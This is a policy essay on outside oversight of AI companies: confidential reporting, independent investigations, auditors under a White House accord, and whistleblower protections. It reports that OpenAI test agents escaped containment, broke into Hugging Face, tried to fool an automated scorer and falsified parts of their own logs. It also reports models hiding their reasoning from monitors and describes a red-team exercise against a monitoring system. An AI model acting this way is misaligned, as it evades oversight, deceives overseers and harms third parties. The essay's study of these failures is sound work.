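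Publishing a summary and giving regulators the details in confidence is a good way to address concerns about trade secrets and security. Auditors in other industries routinely handle confidential material, and OpenAI has already published a description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. This approach protects companies less well from competitors, who might learn from even a vague public statement that a company had shifted much of its computing to internal research. It also cannot spare a company embarrassment if a regulator finds its safeguards inadequate, but oversight would be of little use if regulators could not make such findings.

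The larger problem is that a developer can understate a risk if nobody outside can check. Charnock and colleagues admit this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since the report can be used this way only if the truth comes out, and in California the penalty for a false statement is at most $1 million per violation.

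How useful confidential detail is also depends on what its recipient can do with it. The European Commission could follow up a worrying answer by asking for access to the model, whereas California's adviser could do little, so the public summary matters more in California. If a company publicly claimed that experts reviewed 90 percent of the changes to its training code, an engineer who knew the real figure was 10 percent could recognise the lie, but that engineer would probably never see a confidential report to the emergency office.

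## What can outside investigators see inside an AI company?

Unlike an official who only receives written reports, an outside investigator can check a company's account of itself against its records and question its staff. But for now AI companies mostly decide whom to let in and on what terms.

The value of an outside inquiry depends on four things. **Access** is what the investigators may examine, such as models, logs and staff. **Independence** depends on who chooses the investigators, pays them and sets their questions. **Freedom to publish** is how much of their findings they can report without the company's permission. **Power to compel** is the ability to make the company hand over evidence it would rather withhold. An investigator may have one of these without another. For example, someone working in the company's offices might see nearly everything but be forbidden to tell anyone.

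### When did OpenAI know about the break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes most of these dates from OpenAI's own report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack peaks |
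| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI went public a day after it found the evidence, so a law requiring companies to report known incidents promptly could hardly have made it disclose the incident sooner. The longer delay came earlier, when OpenAI did not yet know what had happened. Its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and the company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. By the time it realised what had happened, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

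OpenAI was slower to disclose that its unreleased mathematics model had posted test results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. Transformer reports that OpenAI announced this on July 20, apparently at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI took the model out of use, although no law required it to. One of its safety researchers said the company had since improved the safeguards and redeployed the model internally.

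Hugging Face had a reason to investigate the break-in and speak about it. Someone who found the test results on GitHub would probably not have known that a model had posted them without permission. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, but companies may well be slower to disclose a failure when no outsider has noticed it.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included access to the models' raw reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents.

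The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an inquiry into the break-in. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried it out. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

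OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. They agreed to answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed the day before, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed.

METR's proposal included a list of the access that a thorough investigation would need. At OpenAI it got some of this:

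| Access METR had proposed | Access it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts of the agents' work | It read about 1,300 with raw reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interview staff | It spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | The origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

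OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and even its own researchers couldn't use it. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant no outsider could test whether the model would do the same again.

The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts showed that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports had described an attempt to steal the answers. Trying to fool the scorer is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated tests to judge whether a model is safe.

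The return visits mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this left a gap, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set on the third visit. Without it, the final report would have rested on about 22% of the 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the rest, which it could have declined to do.

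### What they could not judge

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave several subjects out of the inquiry, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had no transcripts from July 13 to 19, when OpenAI says agents compromised the company's own systems. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check it.

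An outsider who read only the seven answers would therefore understand the agents' behaviour much better than OpenAI's. This is a serious gap when research is secret, because the public most needs an independent view of what the company knew and how it responded.

Some of the other limits did not come from OpenAI's terms. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them.

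The logs were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The examples METR found were all small and easy to spot. It saw no agent successfully alter a log afterwards, but could not rule this out. Investigators who rely on logs need a copy that the agents could not have changed and the company can't delete.

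### Money and redactions

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over six months. The free use was worth less than 1 percent of that, so it is very unlikely to have led METR to write a favourable report.

METR depends on companies more for access than for money, and an investigator that needs future invitations has a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks it to be. METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relations with companies and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

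OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not know whether a redaction hid a trade secret or the main finding.

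### OpenAI's reasons and the case for compulsory investigation

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

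OpenAI's concern about its intellectual property was reasonable. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to a rival, and each additional person who sees it could leak it. Attackers also target investigators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But protecting intellectual property doesn't explain every restriction. Investigators could have judged how quickly OpenAI responded to the early signals without learning how it designs its models.

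Critics objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, and suggested that legislators require this for serious incidents if companies would not agree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the break-in was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

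The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides what to investigate without needing an airline's invitation. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes its own findings. Aircraft manufacturers supply technical experts but don't write the analysis. The board can't fine anyone or order changes, so its influence depends on the quality of its reports. A similar body for AI would be able to criticize a company without worrying about whether it would be invited back.

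There are good objections to copying this model. A plane crash is obvious, but only the company may know that its model has misbehaved. An investigating board would therefore need companies to report incidents, and it is doubtful that any state law would have required OpenAI to report this one. Few people outside the companies have the skills for the work. Air-accident inquiries often take a year or more, while METR and Redwood published theirs 44 days after the period they examined. Staff might also be less forthcoming if they were compelled to answer, because the company's lawyers would want to check every answer.

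The last objection is the weakest, because aircraft manufacturers cooperate with the NTSB even though it can compel them to. A board could also begin with a quick, narrow inquiry, as METR did, and then pursue the questions that OpenAI ruled out. The power to compel cooperation would be most useful against a company that refused to let anyone in.

### Anthropic's offer to METR

Access has widened since August. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction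 in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic still gives some evaluators better terms than others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators examine a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish.

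Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison holds for access, but unlike a bank, Anthropic chose who would inspect it and has no legal obligation to continue.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a leading AI laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none. METR's experience at OpenAI, where three people could not read the records of one incident without relying heavily on AI, supports his objection.

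Anthropic excludes model architecture because it sees a high risk of leaks, according to The Wall Street Journal. But architecture, a model's basic design, can affect how safely people can supervise the model. The inquiry at OpenAI was possible largely because the models wrote out their reasoning, and some researchers fear that new designs will let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. METR's staff at Anthropic could notice if a finished model wrote out less of its reasoning, but they might not learn of the planned change until it was too late to argue against it.

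OpenAI let outsiders in again for an exercise that METR described in October. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. The exercise covered part of what the July inquiry had left out, namely whether the company's safeguards work.

### What can readers conclude from a redacted report?

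METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models, and has published two reviews of the August report. The October 20 review covered the section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the November 5 review covered the section on models automating AI research.

Outside reviewers are especially useful if the company shows them evidence that the public can't see, because other readers can't tell whether that evidence supports the company's conclusions.

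Redactions made in good faith can still give readers too much confidence in a company's monitoring. The company may have a sound security reason to withhold a detailed example of monitoring that failed, while an example of monitoring that worked is usually safer to publish. If it withholds failures more often than successes, its public record will make the monitoring look better than it is.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a redaction that may have gone too far. Anthropic completely redacted an incident that its own model, Claude, had rated among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned. In Claude's assessment, Anthropic could have published an abstract version instead. A company can often describe what went wrong and how serious it was without giving the technical details. Where it can't, an outsider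 who has read the original could at least tell the public whether the redacted material makes the company look better or worse.

METR cannot make Anthropic change anything, but its reviews can have some effect. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of models automating AI research. The second version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

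### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

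The auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work. This is more useful than checking whether the company followed its procedures, as the audits required by Illinois from 2028 will do. But under the accord the auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish the results or send them to the government. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither provides for a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing.

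According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. The auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

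*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the pledges were still voluntary and that the companies had set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

### How the arrangements compare

The scores below run from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). They are rough judgments based on the published terms, and scores for arrangements that have barely begun could easily change.

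| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI | 2: many transcripts, but not the main model | 1: no fee, but OpenAI limited the scope | 1: OpenAI could redact anything non-public | 0 |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | 3: close to that of risk staff, except for architecture | 2: Anthropic chose METR but can't veto its findings | 2: narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | 0 |
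| SecureBio's review at Anthropic | 1: one subject | 1: Anthropic chose the reviewer and the subject | 0: needs approval | 0 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet known | 1: each company hires its own | 0: reports go to the board | 0 |
| A body like the NTSB, if Congress created one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Freedom to publish can partly make up for an investigator's lack of power to compel disclosure. If Anthropic refused to show METR something important, METR could say so publicly, and customers and legislators might draw their own conclusions. An auditor who reports only to the board can't apply that pressure, and the pressure has no effect on a company that never invites investigators in.

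Even very good access may not reveal a secret project. METR's staff at Anthropic can see roughly what the company's risk teams see, so a project that the leadership hid from those teams would probably be hidden from METR too. METR would then need to hear about it from someone on the project. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, but telling METR about a project that the leadership wanted to hide would be much riskier for an employee.

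## Can AI company staff report what they know?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time AI matches human abilities, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that May. OpenAI asked him to promise never to disparage it, and made his equity (the stake in the company he had already earned) conditional on that promise. He refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million, while Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the main whistleblower proposals, puts it at about $1.7 million. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

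In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

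### Why staff keep quiet

Equity gives an AI company an unusual hold over its staff. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures showing median pay for an Anthropic engineer of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Staff at a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which should loosen its hold, but people who lose their jobs usually still forfeit shares they have not yet earned.

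Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by GAO, the congressional auditors, which found that employees often don't know which terms are unenforceable. In July 2024 insiders said that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they raised concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

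Most OpenAI staff also work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without proving misconduct. A dismissed employee who suspects retaliation has to show what the real reason was. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other staff notice this.

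Employees on work visas risk losing their right to stay in the United States as well as their jobs. Someone on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

### Warnings about lawful dangers

A federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. Federal protections for private employees generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. California's general whistleblower law is broader, but it still covers only reports of legal violations. It protects any employee who reports a violation of federal, state or local law, either inside the company or to a government agency, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California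 Policy Working Group*.

Some states go further. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the usual rule, and Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger. An employee's protection can therefore depend on which state's law governs the job.

The California working group's draft seemed to suggest protecting staff who warn about risks that break no law only if the company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies. Their objection seems right, and SB 53, California's AI transparency law, adopted a different test.

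### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting specified types of danger to designated recipients. It also forbids contracts and policies that would prevent those reports.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this definition ambiguous. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may fall outside it, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a breach of SB 53. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

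To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second test is hard to meet because a catastrophic risk means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If an OpenAI employee had warned in June 2026 that a test enclosure was weak and that a model might break into another company, the warning would probably not have qualified unless the employee reasonably expected harm on that scale.

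The text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists four recipients for employees' reports: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own summaries of internal risk.

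Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the company must send the person who reported a monthly update and give quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and their lawyers' fees.

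### What EU law protects

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the two laws. They can report inside the organisation or to the authorities, and can also go public in some circumstances, such as when they risk retaliation. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law allows public disclosure.

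The AI Office runs an encrypted reporting tool that lets people answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it has authority over the matter, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

Anyone who learns of a problem through work can use the AI Office's reporting tool, including someone in San Francisco. But the ban on retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law, according to a guide by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders. An American employee would have to rely on the AI Office to keep the report confidential.

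The EU rules also cover only reports of breaches of the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to models a company is still testing. If they are right, an employee who reports a danger from such a model may not be reporting a breach.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover far more people and dangers than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

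The protections would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

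Congress has not passed the bill. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add other provisions to the defence bill at the end of November. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

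Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identified several gaps in it in July 2026. They worry most about the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. They know of no other federal whistleblower law with this requirement. The company could point to almost any response as a defence.

The bill also does not cover violations of state law, although the states have passed most of the new rules for AI companies. An employee who reported a false statement that violated SB 53 would get no federal protection unless the report also revealed a federal violation, a security lapse or a mishandled danger.

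It is also unclear how courts would treat equity. Suppose an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, wins a case after a year out of work. If "back pay" means only salary, double back pay is 2 × $278,500 = $557,000, the same amount the engineer would have earned that year. If it includes equity, the award is $1,114,000. A court could add damages for lost shares, but judges have called such losses speculative, as Gitau and colleagues note in arguing that the bill should mention equity expressly.

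The bill has other gaps that affect whistleblowers before any court decides. It does not address immigration status, so a visa holder could have to leave the country long before the 180 days were up. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but would not punish the company for writing one that scares staff into silence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already prohibits such agreements, and one case under its rule ended in an $18 million penalty.

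### One danger and three witnesses

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco has an unreleased model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Hundreds of staff can use it with the safeguards switched off, and managers have decided to keep it that way. Suppose this breaks no American law. Three people find out and tell the FBI: an employee on the safety team, a contractor who maintains the servers, and a researcher from a non-profit that is testing the model without payment.

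For the EU, the table assumes instead that all three have contracts under EU law and report an apparent breach of the AI Act to the AI Office.

| Witness | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Protected | Protected, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Same as the employee | Protected |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected against the AI company | Probably protected |

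The safety employee is in the strongest position, but the federal protection is less certain than it looks. If managers had sent an email asking staff to use the model carefully, the company could argue that the email was an appropriate response.

The federal bill does not cover the evaluator because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. The non-profit could not punish its own researcher for the report, but the AI company could cut off the researcher's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would fix this by covering anyone a company gives access under a written agreement. The change seems especially worthwhile now that companies are inviting evaluators into their offices, where they may see things few employees see.

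SB 53 would protect most employees no better than it protects the contractor. If an engineer with no safety duties had found the model, only the federal bill would clearly protect them for telling the FBI about this danger, which breaks no law.

### Who receives reports inside the companies?

In October 2024, after the dispute over its confidentiality agreements, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found the policy quite general, with little detail on how the company would protect people who used it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee later sued or went to a regulator. An employee who suspects senior management of wrongdoing therefore has reason to hesitate, though the lawyers may well handle many reports fairly.

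In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Anthropic had already said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive could go to the board, which avoided one possible conflict of interest.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what became of them. OpenAI had not agreed to this by December 2025. Such figures would help staff judge whether a channel works, although a low number could mean either that little was wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. Koch said one company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

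### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on AI safety and warned colleagues about new model designs that would be harder for people to understand or control.

Balesni had helped write a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot see. He says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Greenblatt also worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact.

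On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

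OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

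The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

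Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. OpenAI had good reason to investigate a leak about the design of its models, and disappearing messages can destroy evidence of who was responsible. But Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and privacy is an ordinary reason to use them. OpenAI may also have honestly but wrongly believed that the three had broken its rules.

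The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what they can learn from the case. They know that three people who raised safety concerns lost their jobs, two of them apparently over contact with outside groups, but they can't tell exactly what conduct OpenAI found unacceptable. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, but that reaction would be natural. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect both trade secrets and employees.

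Current law would probably not have helped much. SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to METR, because METR is not among the recipients it lists. The researchers' internal warnings might qualify for protection, but a worry about future model designs may be too general to count as a "specific and substantial danger". The federal bill could have made more difference. If the researchers showed that a protected internal warning had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It could no longer rely on a general reference to sensitive information.

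### Speaking to reporters

In November 2026 Axios reported that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The sources said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

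OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In their reported replies, neither company disputed the descriptions of the tests.

The report has so many sources that it is hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance. But readers can't examine the tests or tell how many of the sources saw them directly. The sources' anonymity makes the report harder to check, but it was probably their main protection, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers disclosures to the press.

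The report may still prompt officials to ask for better evidence. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. The federal bill would protect staff who gave such information to a member of Congress, if it concerned a danger or violation the bill covers.

### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

Companies reasonably fear that staff will call any leak whistleblowing. Once a rival has read about a model design, the leak can't be undone. Both SB 53 and the federal bill limit this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline or office that would handle trade secrets carefully and have a procedure for acting on the reports it receives.

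A confidential channel is of little use if nobody acts on the reports, as Peter Buxtun found with his complaints about the Tuskegee study. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect staff who disclose information publicly if reporting has failed or is likely to fail, or if the danger is serious and imminent, but never if the information is classified. This seems a fair compromise, though an employee who wrongly judged an official response inadequate could reveal a valuable secret unnecessarily.

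Security measures are harder to reconcile with protecting whistleblowers. In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats. The suppliers would also have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Foreign governments try to steal AI models, so companies need records of who has opened sensitive files. But those records could also identify an employee who copied a document for the attorney general. A company could reduce this risk by requiring someone outside the accused managers' control to approve any search of a suspected whistleblower's messages.

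Some reports will be wrong, for example because an engineer read an alarming log without knowing that it came from a deliberate test. SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who are reasonably mistaken, because an employee who had to be certain would often wait too long. A company may have to spend some time and pay legal fees to respond to a mistaken report to an official, but a mistaken story in the press could damage its reputation for years. This is another reason to make the official channels work well enough that staff want to use them first.

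Stronger protection also has drawbacks. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a report to gain some protection, though the company could rebut the presumption with evidence. They also propose prison terms of up to five years for managers in the worst cases. That might deter deliberate retaliation, but it could also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained. Protecting outside evaluators and banning agreements that discourage lawful reports would carry much less of that risk.
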